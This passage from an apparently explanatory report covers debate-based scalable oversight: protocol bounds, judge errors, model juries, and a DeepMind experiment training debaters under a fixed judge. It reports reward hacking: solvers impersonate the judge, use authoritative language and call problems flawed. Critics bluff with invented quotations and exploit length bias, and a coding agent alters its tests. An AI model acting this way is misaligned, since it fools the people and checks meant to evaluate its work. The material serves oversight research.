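If the sensitivity is at most *ρ* in every round, a false claim leads to a false subclaim with probability at least 1/*ρ* per round, so after *d* rounds the judge catches a lying defender with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, this is 1/64 per run. The chance that a lying defender survives *N* runs is then at most (63/64)^*N*, which falls below 1 percent at *N* = 293. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the full tree ends in 99³, or 970,299, questions.

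The reduction is large, but the number of runs needed still rises quickly with depth. At depth ten, 4¹⁰ is about a million, and 99 percent confidence could take 4.8 million runs.

Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both players. The opponent's strategy doesn't depend on the defender's, and it requires no knowledge of the subject or of which answer is wrong, so an obfuscated argument gives a liar no extra protection. A computer program could therefore play the opponent, as long as someone has checked that the subclaims bear on the claim. The calculation is easy for simple aggregators such as a majority vote, but it can be hard for others because the number of blocks may grow exponentially with the number of subclaims.

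Repeated runs are riskier for an honest defender that sometimes makes mistakes. If it loses one run in a thousand by mistake and the judge rejects the claim after any loss, the judge has about a 25 percent chance of rejecting its claim over 293 runs. The judge could instead estimate the share of runs the defender loses, since a liar loses at least 1 in 64, but a reliable estimate would take more runs.

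Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same tree if it treats human judgment as a black box. They let the opponent and the judge work together, see the whole tree and exchange any messages they like with the defender. Suppose they consult human judgment *m* times, counting the opponent's own predictions of what people would say. To reach the right verdict with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whatever the human answers are, they need

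*m* ≥ (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d*.

For 99 percent reliability with *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the minimum is 0.98 × 64, which rounds up to 63 consultations. The protocol's 293 runs are less than five times this minimum. The result assumes that every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and that every question at the bottom of the tree is different.

The vote of 99 papers shows why the limit exists. No matter how the checkers divide their attention among the 66 supporting papers, some group of 17 receives at most 17/66 of it. If people would reject exactly those 17, the majority disappears, but the checkers probably won't notice. In a deeper tree, the same thing happens at each level, so the probabilities multiply.

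Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's part to a single human judgment, but the players would have to work through all 970,299 questions. The lower bound shows that for arguments like these, players trying to avoid most of that work can't reduce it below about *ρ*^*d*.

### Arguments that stability rules out

Both protocols handle proofs poorly, because a single wrong step invalidates a proof. A proof of 1,024 steps has a sensitivity of 1,024, so any strict limit excludes it. The defender could instead split it in half ten times, which keeps the sensitivity at 2 in each round. But over ten rounds these multiply to 2¹⁰, which is also 1,024, and reaching 99 percent confidence would take about 4,700 runs, which is more work than checking every step.

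Barnes made this objection in her replies to Brown-Cohen and Irving. She admired the mathematics but said it didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post and shouldn't change anyone's view of the problem much. A protocol can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficult part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and the stability condition excludes any honest argument in which small errors accumulate.

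Some of those arguments may have stable alternatives. Brown-Cohen and Irving say a stable version exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, because a majority vote can still be right when a few of them are wrong. Barnes thought the honest players in her physics debates might have done better with independent lines of evidence. But the judge needs some reason to believe the evidence is independent. If 40 of the 66 supporting papers used the same faulty dataset, one mistake would overturn the majority.

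The honest player must also know the answers to the subclaims. Irving pointed out that one can mathematically rewrite a problem so that many separate facts bear on it, which makes the argument stable. This doesn't help if the honest player can't work out those facts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that players write mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer can check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems fall into one of these two groups. A long engineering argument may fit neither, because every step might matter and each still needs a human to assess it.

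It isn't clear how often the problem arises in practice. Barnes thought her recipe for obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim. Irving said in 2025 that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem, and he hoped to build datasets that test for it directly.

### One player for robust computations

If a conclusion would still hold despite some errors, random checks may be enough without an opponent. Chen and colleagues study a single prover that carries out a long plan with many questions for people. They call the plan *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction *ε* of the human answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol for such plans has three steps.

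1. The prover carries out the plan and records every question and answer. It sends the verifier a short code, computed from the record, that prevents it from changing any entry later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that these answers, used in the plan, lead to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/*ε* entries at random, has the prover reveal them and checks the answers against human judgment.

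Suppose a plan asks a million questions and is 1 percent robust. If the claimed result is false, more than 10,000 of the recorded answers must be wrong. A verifier that checks 200 answers misses all the errors with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. With 459 answers, the probability falls below 1 percent. These probabilities would be the same for a plan with a billion questions.

The cryptography is secure only against a prover with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against an unlimited prover, but these require more work from the verifier. They suggest making plans more robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This should help with random slips, but not if everyone makes the same mistake.

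Their condition is closely related to sensitivity. Li and colleagues show that an *ε*-robust combination of answers has a sensitivity of at most about 1/*ε*. Chen and colleagues check every entry with equal probability, whereas calculating sensitivity allows more checks on the answers that matter most. The single-prover protocol also needs an exact description of the whole computation in advance, while the defender in a recursive debate can work out the decomposition as it goes. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to describe.

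Any protocol with one prover needs some assumption of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that no single-prover protocol works for every computation that consults a black box. If a computation's result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier has to check them all.

### Beyond black-box judgment

A protocol could do better than these limits only by using some knowledge of how human judgment works. For example, Chen and colleagues show that if the black box follows a low-degree polynomial (one with only fairly small powers), the verifier needs just one query, even when the computation isn't robust. Two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points, so a prover that has recorded even one false answer will almost certainly fail a check at a random point.

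This doesn't carry over easily to people. The random point usually doesn't correspond to any real question, so there is nothing to ask a person. Chen and colleagues see the result as a step towards handling black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn to predict, but they have no protocol for that broader class.

Li and colleagues say that applying the methods behind Shamir's single-prover theorem to human judgment would require something like reading the code that produces the judgment, which they consider implausible. They think relaxing the black-box assumption less than this might still help.

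They also ask whether a protocol could make better use of the opponent, which in their own protocol only has to pick subclaims at random. An opponent that can solve the same problems as the defender might be able to exploit the defender's limitations. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can detect when the players understand an argument well enough to know which branch would contain a mistake. In the RSA-2048 debate, the players can quickly tell whether a lemma about the primality test is correct, but they can't quickly tell which range contains a factor. A protocol that could establish this difference could accept the proof even though it depends on every step.

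## Choosing judges and allowing for their errors

Most of the proofs about debate define the correct answer as whatever people would say when asked a small enough question, but real judges get some small questions wrong. Asking smaller questions helps a judge who can't review everything, without preventing these errors. A lawyer without time to read a whole contract can rule on one clause instead, but will still misjudge it if they misunderstand that kind of clause.

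### Random and systematic errors

Two judges can both be right 60 percent of the time but make different kinds of errors. A *noisy* judge has a 60 percent chance of being right on every question. A *biased* judge is always right on 60 percent of questions and always wrong on the other 40 percent.

Suppose each judge answers each question 101 times, independently, and we take the majority answer. The noisy judge's majority answer is right about 98 percent of the time. The biased judge gives the same answer all 101 times, so its majority answer is still right on only 60 percent of questions.

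The difference is larger when a player can influence which question the judge gets. The noisy judge has a 40 percent chance of error on every question, so a dishonest player gains nothing by steering. But it wins every time if it can steer the biased judge to one of the 40 percent of questions that judge always gets wrong. If an argument has ten subclaims and each has an independent 40 percent chance of falling in the judge's blind spots, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 percent.

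Training makes this worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimising AI systems that do safety research leaves behind the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Asking more people can make the majority more likely to be wrong when a misconception is common. If 60 percent of people get a question wrong, the majority of a random group of 101 will get it wrong about 98 percent of the time.

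### Letting the opponent overrule some answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving proposed a way to allow for systematic errors without knowing where they are. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions drawn from some distribution *μ*. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob also chooses a set of questions that covers at most *ε* of *μ*, and whenever the debate puts one of them to the judge, he may replace the judge's answer with his own.

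If Bob has unlimited computing power, he can overrule exactly the answers that people get wrong. He can also overrule correct answers, so Alice wins only if her argument would survive changes to any set of answers up to a fraction *ε* of the total. In the vote of 99 papers, if *ε* is 10 percent of those 99 answers, Bob can overrule nine. He would need to overrule 17 to defeat a claim that 66 papers support, but only one to defeat a claim that 50 support. The rule therefore favours the same arguments as the stability condition.

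Bob's set would be far too large to write down, so a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, stands in for it, as in cross-examination. The system saves Cliff after the players see the main question but before they debate it. Whenever a question reaches the judge, the system asks a fresh copy of Cliff whether it is in the set. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions from *μ* shows whether he rejects too many. The weakness is that Cliff must work out in advance which of a vast number of possible answers to distrust.

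The choice of *μ* is a bigger problem. It could describe the questions people normally answer or the questions that trained players bring to the judge, and the two may be very different. Suppose people are wrong on 1 percent of ordinary questions. If the players' tactics lead every debate into that 1 percent, the judge is wrong every time, so reliability on ordinary questions doesn't make the protocol safe.

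Measuring Bob's allowance on ordinary questions creates the opposite problem. If there are a million of them, 1 percent is 10,000, so Bob can overrule all 99 answers about the papers. A reader raised a similar objection about a debate over whether a particular program ever stops. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny share of all answers about programs, so Bob can overrule them all, and Alice can't win unless she can prove her claim unaided.

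Readers also asked how anyone could measure *ε* when nobody has the correct answers. One suggestion was to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions and compare the results. The other was to raise *ε* until the protocol stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly. This second suggestion came with the admission that it "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as a developer can get while keeping the protocol useful, which may be less than people's actual error rate requires.

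### People who start from a false belief

Prior beliefs are a likely source of systematic error, because people who share a false belief tend to make the same mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct such beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each.

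Each false statement fits a more general false belief. Someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They are more likely to accept the false alternative, that the government funded exploratory research and gave up.

The study collected 507 human decisions across five experiments. Participants first stated their general belief, then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate conditions, they read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to 100 words per turn, then chose again. About half the participants began with the false general belief. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, unlike those in the reading-comprehension experiments.

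| Protocol | People | Right before | Right after | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | – | 53 → 57 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests), and the small decline with consultancy was not. Consultancy still raised people's confidence the most.

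But 57.6 percent is close to the 50 percent that guessing would produce. The judges got 53 of 92 answers right, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 47 to 67 percent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate improved these judges' answers than that it made them more accurate than guessing.

The debate group also began about ten points below the others, so some of the gap would have closed even if people had merely guessed again. But of the 23 people who changed their answer, 19 went from wrong to right, compared with about 13 or 14 expected from random switching. This suggests that guessing again doesn't fully explain the improvement.

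Accuracy improved most among people with the false general belief, from 20 to 44 percent, but they were still wrong more often than right. Among people with the true belief, it rose from 62 to 70 percent. The study was too small to establish either change separately, and no outside experts had checked the statements.

### Model judges in the same debates

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from language models. The table shows judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

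| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved and only Gemma clearly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six points after debate and about eight after consultancy. The title's contrast between people and models partly reflects their different starting points. The models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had less to gain, and most still finished well above the human judges.

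The smallest models' losses came from favouring whichever argument came first. Gemma chose correctly 68 percent of the time when the true side came first and 27 percent when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect in the version of the test where Carro and colleagues compared the two orders.

To imitate human priors, the researchers also told the models which general belief to hold. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent when the belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 percent when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro partly overcame a false belief, with its accuracy rising from 4 to 20 percent. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these results are hard to compare with those for people, because a model that keeps an assigned belief may simply be following instructions.

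They suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, but not so much more that the judge can't follow them. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that people improved, since people were probably further behind the debaters than any of the models were.

### Juries and shared blind spots

A jury might reduce systematic errors if its members are wrong on different questions. Suppose each of three judges is always wrong on a particular 10 percent of questions. If they all fail on the same questions, a majority vote is also wrong on 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 percent of questions, and with seven judges this falls to about 0.3 percent. A player can still look for questions the majority gets wrong, but there are far fewer of them.

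Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop this idea in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three show that judges' systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also predict that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias. They think a jury should be assessed on the worst claims an adversary can reach rather than on its average performance over ordinary claims.

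Carro and colleagues tested juries on average claims. They grouped their human participants after the fact into 72 panels of three people who had read the same debate. When each vote counted in proportion to the voter's confidence, the panels' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it (p = .028). With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent.

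Most of this gain came from the debate itself. Individual judges, drawn from largely the same participants, were right 61.3 percent of the time after reading a debate, so combining their votes added only a few points. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 67 percent by majority vote.

Talking in small groups after the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

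Discussion could do harm when the judges were models. Carro and colleagues built panels in which a bare majority held either the true or the false general belief, then counted how often judges in the minority changed their answer.

| Panel | Right minority gives way | Wrong minority gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
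| Three judges drawn from several models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from several models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges who were right changed their answers during discussion more often than judges who were wrong. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The difference within the three-judge uniform panels could be chance, and the reversal is statistically clear only with seven judges. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

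Carro and colleagues found that making a uniform panel reach consensus lowered its accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. They counted the 4.1 percent of cases in which the panel failed to agree as wrong, so deadlock could account for much of the loss. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *Judging with Many Minds*. When model judges debated one another, their biases grew sharply after the first round.

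### Why similar models add so little

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how far a model's errors repeat when it judges the same item several times. Their *error correlation*, *ρ*, places a real judge on a scale from the noisy judge (*ρ* = 0), which has the same chance of an error on every question, to the biased judge (*ρ* = 1), which gives the same verdict on a question every time.

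To predict how a jury will do, they let each question have its own probability *q* of a correct vote, which varies from question to question according to a beta distribution:

*q* ~ Beta(*ps*, (1 − *p*)*s*), with *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1,

where *p* is the judge's average accuracy. For a judge that is right 60 percent of the time, three votes give an accuracy of 64.8 percent if *ρ* is 0, but only 60.3 percent if *ρ* is 0.7.

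On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation between votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for four Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. These judges are much closer to the biased judge than to the noisy one. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. Predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by eight or nine percentage points when they assumed independent votes, and by less than one when they allowed for the correlation.

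Combining models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

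9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The nine-model panel was right on 72.0 percent of items, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member and about 94 percent for nine independent judges of the same quality. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

By the same measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the truth, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be cases where they consistently read a sentence differently from most people.

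### Selecting, instructing and testing judges

One good judge can be better than a panel. On another of Kohli's datasets, the best model was right 84.2 percent of the time and the panel 77.7 percent. But Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best model, and the best model differs by task. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, a different judge came first on each of three sets of comparisons. A developer therefore has to compare candidate judges on questions like those they will judge in debates, using independently established answers.

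A judge can also be too weak for debate to help. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the split in their results on code and puzzles as a capability threshold the judge must reach. Above that threshold, a longer exchange may make up for some of the judge's weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), adding a rebuttal brought accuracy with a weakened judge close to that with a standard judge and no rebuttal.

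People may know things that models don't, but developers can't rely on this for long. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier successes of simple oversight protocols. They concluded that such knowledge had probably contributed to those successes and that the advantage shrinks as models improve.

Instructions should address the errors a particular judge makes. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, at least 70 percent of the judge's errors were acceptances of wrong solutions. It makes sense to tell such a judge to be more sceptical. In the weakest combination, the judge made both kinds of error about equally often, so the same instruction would have replaced some wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Telling a judge to trust every objection isn't safe either, because critics invented faults in 3 to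 11 percent of the programming cases.

As easy tests of a judge, Yang and colleagues recommend swapping the order of the two answers and adding harmless padding to one of them. When they swapped the order, MiniMax-M2.7, one of their more accurate judges, changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts. They also advise developers to report the error correlation of any jury and to keep the raw output. They learned the last point from their own debate experiment, in which accuracy rose by up to 32 points. When the software couldn't parse a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for the first answer, and they hadn't kept the data needed to see how often this happened.

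Random testing is poor at finding rare blind spots. If a judge is always wrong about one question in a hundred, a tester needs 299 random questions for a 95 percent chance of finding one that the judge gets wrong, and a single failure may not reveal the pattern. A player trained to win can try far more arguments than that. A more demanding test is to give a strong player the wrong side and reward it for persuading the judge.

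In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a fixed judge became less accurate as a consultant optimised in this way grew more capable, but its accuracy stayed level under debate. When the judges kept training against the debaters and consultants, debate was about as effective as consultancy. Continuing to train the judge may therefore provide some of the protection that an opponent does.

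### When to abstain

Letting judges leave some cases undecided can make them more accurate on the others. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 74.0 percent. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0 percent, but only 27.6 percent of the verdicts remained. With that threshold, judges would decide about 28 of every 100 debates and get seven wrong, compared with 39 wrong if they decided all 100. They would also lose about 41 correct verdicts.

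UK AISI has suggested a less wasteful version for training, which weights each human rating by the rater's confidence. This works only if more confident ratings tend to be more accurate. In consultancy, people became much more confident without becoming more accurate. Model judges assigned a false belief were usually less confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

Agreement among several models is not a reliable sign that they are right, either. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. A developer who consulted people only when the models disagreed would miss these errors.

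The scoring rules also have to cover cases where the judge abstains. If both players get half a point, a player that expects to lose has a reason to confuse the judge. In a protocol where one player defends a claim, the designer can instead treat the claim as not accepted when the judge abstains. This removes the defender's incentive to confuse the judge but gives the opponent one.

None of these signals shows that a question is of a kind people have never been tested on. Irving has therefore suggested looking for protocols that compare the questions arising in a debate with questions people usually get right, and that report uncertainty when the two differ too much. He compares this to using Newtonian physics while knowing the speeds and scales at which experiments have confirmed it. A physicist can tell that a problem is outside that range without having the theory that would solve it.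 The drawback is that people can't use some of the AI systems' knowledge. If people most need advice on unfamiliar questions, the protocol will abstain on those, and Irving accepts that it would then not be competitive with less cautious methods.

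## Training models under the protocol

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments since then have had already trained models debate and measured how often the judge was right. In training, each verdict also changes how the models argue the next time. A flaw in the judge that rarely matters in a single debate can ruin a training run, because the models argue before the same judge thousands of times.

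### How a verdict becomes a reward

In RLHF, people's ratings of a model's answers serve as its reward. When another model gives the ratings, the method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a paper from Google DeepMind, adds a critic to this method.

1. The model reads a problem and, as the solver, writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a criticism of it.
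3. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem, the solution and the criticism and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times, because its verdict can vary. The judge itself never changes during training.
4. The solver's reward is the share *r* of the votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. With six votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
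5. The training program updates the model from its attempts in both roles.

The rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, which doesn't change the players' incentives. None of these steps uses the correct answer to the problem.

After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first response. In a post about the work, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver ends up giving correct answers.

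Training is a harder test of a protocol than a single debate because it finds and reinforces whatever persuades the judge. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that fools the judge. A test of 100 debates would miss the trick about 90 percent of the time. But if each round of training raises the odds of the trick by 10 percent, the trick will appear in half of all answers after about 73 rounds.

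Mistaken rewards may also affect behaviour outside the task. The DeepMind researchers give the example of a coding agent that alters the tests its program has to pass. If training rewards this often enough, the model may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. Preventing mistaken rewards is the researchers' main reason for training with debate.

### The first gain from training

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to train debaters in 2023, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success a year later. Its authors first trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself about short stories that the judge could not read.

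The model was trained with *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of responses. The model wrote several speeches for the same side of a debate, and the training program estimated how confident the judge would be in that side after each one. The program then made the model more likely to write the speeches that scored higher.

The researchers also had to train the judge, because an unmodified GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72 percent of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time. They trained it on human verdicts from earlier experiments until its stated confidence matched how often it was right.

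Training a model to debate raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The experimenters assigned the sides, so the model had to defend a wrong answer in half its debates. The study could therefore show that the judge chose better between two given answers, but not that the model had learned to give better answers itself.

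### The DeepMind experiment

The DeepMind team let the solver choose its answer. The player was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Each had a known answer, which the team used only to measure the results. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself. The player started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

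For comparison, the team trained one solver with no critic and another that was rewarded for matching the true answer. The second shows roughly how much training with a perfect judge could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a criticism | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answer | 1 | 77.3% |

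Debate therefore closed this share of the gap between the ordinary judge and the true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45 percent.

The 45 percent is a rough figure. The published error bounds imply that debate's gain was between about 0.7 and 3.5 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they are all likely to succeed if the problem is easy. The figure for the top of the gap also comes from a single training run.

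More importantly, without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. The team knew the correct answers, so they could have avoided the fall by stopping training at the peak. But a developer who needs a judge because nobody knows the answers can't see when accuracy peaks.

### Measuring whether the judge still works

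To track how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, the team used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). Let *TP* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the number of right answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

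The value is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The invented figures below show how the value changes for 100 answers, 70 of them right.

| State of the judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
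| Solver has learned to fool it | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Critic has learned to fool it | 35 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.38 | 62% | 0.38 |

In the second row, the judge is still 72 percent accurate, but only because most answers are right and it accepts nearly everything. The reward has gone up, so a developer watching only the reward would think training was going well. The MCC falls no matter which player is fooling the judge.

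In the DeepMind runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. This stability matters more than the two-point gain in accuracy, because a judge that can still distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones can keep training the solver to do mathematics. The team suspects that the stability also caused the higher peak, but they haven't established the mechanism.

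The transcripts show that, without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic, to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions when training was 30 percent complete, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

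Tricks like these also transfer easily, because a phrase that fools the judge can work on any problem, whereas much of mathematics is specific to one problem. When the team trained on a fifth of the problems, rewards based on true answers rose quickly in training, but the gains carried over poorly to unseen problems. Gains in rewards from the judge carried over better.

Solvers trained with a critic didn't learn the impersonation, although they still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about wording, such as whether a number had to be real. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.

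In one test, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, once revealing that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Further training with these rewards led it to ignore the instruction and reach about the same peak accuracy as before. The team calls this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one with a misleading prompt.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

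In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer responses and soon won on almost every problem. It had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments, and the solver's accuracy collapsed.

The critic has an advantage because it speaks second and can fit its argument to a solution it has already seen, while the solver has to write something that will withstand any criticism. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, right and wrong answers earn the solver the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

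The team therefore limited criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. Its hidden reasoning had no length limit. Accuracy and training behaviour were similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the game.

A critic that finds a subtle error in a long proof may need more than the 150-word limit to explain it to a weaker reader, and a critic that can't explain the error can't stop the solver from being rewarded for it. The DeepMind team considers judge hacking the default outcome of debate training unless the designer restricts the players. They don't know of a restriction that prevents bluster without also cutting useful explanation.

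A separate test suggests that explanation is difficult. The team kept the solver fixed and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes may have been too noisy for the critic to learn from.

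### An extra round for a weaker judge

The team also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver then learned to hack the judge faster. A critic slowed this, and a rebuttal by the solver slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's without a rebuttal, but declined at about the same rate. A rebuttal did not help the standard judge, because that judge was already resisting the hacking without one.

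The arguments were poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution. The solver's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics after reading both sides than after reading the criticism alone. The extra round seems to have helped by letting the solver contest false accusations, not by making either player more honest.

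### Why other experiments came out differently

Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 project that trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Accuracy rose there too, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic did this by making spurious criticisms.

The two results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the judge's verdicts from the comparison that trains the solver. Many training methods compare several answers to the same problem and reinforce those that score above their average. Suppose a right answer scores 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. If a blustering critic cuts these to 0.4 and 0.1, the judge rejects the right answer more often than not, but training still favours it because it scores higher than the wrong one. The solver stops learning only when the critic wins so consistently that the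 difference between the scores disappears, as may have happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

The experiments also differed in how much the models had left to learn. The other project used an easier set of problems, on which its player, Qwen3-30B, and its judge were already near their best. The DeepMind team thinks this is why that project limited the player's reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of that project's gain in accuracy may therefore have come from the player learning to work within the limit. In the DeepMind experiment, the player still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

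Another disagreement concerns whether the critic needs training at all. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, a solver trained against a fixed critic did no better than one without a critic. But *debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that an untrained critic provided nearly all the benefit. Its researchers imitated training by selection. For each problem, they generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism, and had a judge score the results. If the solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), picking the best of *n* random draws selects the solution of rank *k* with probability

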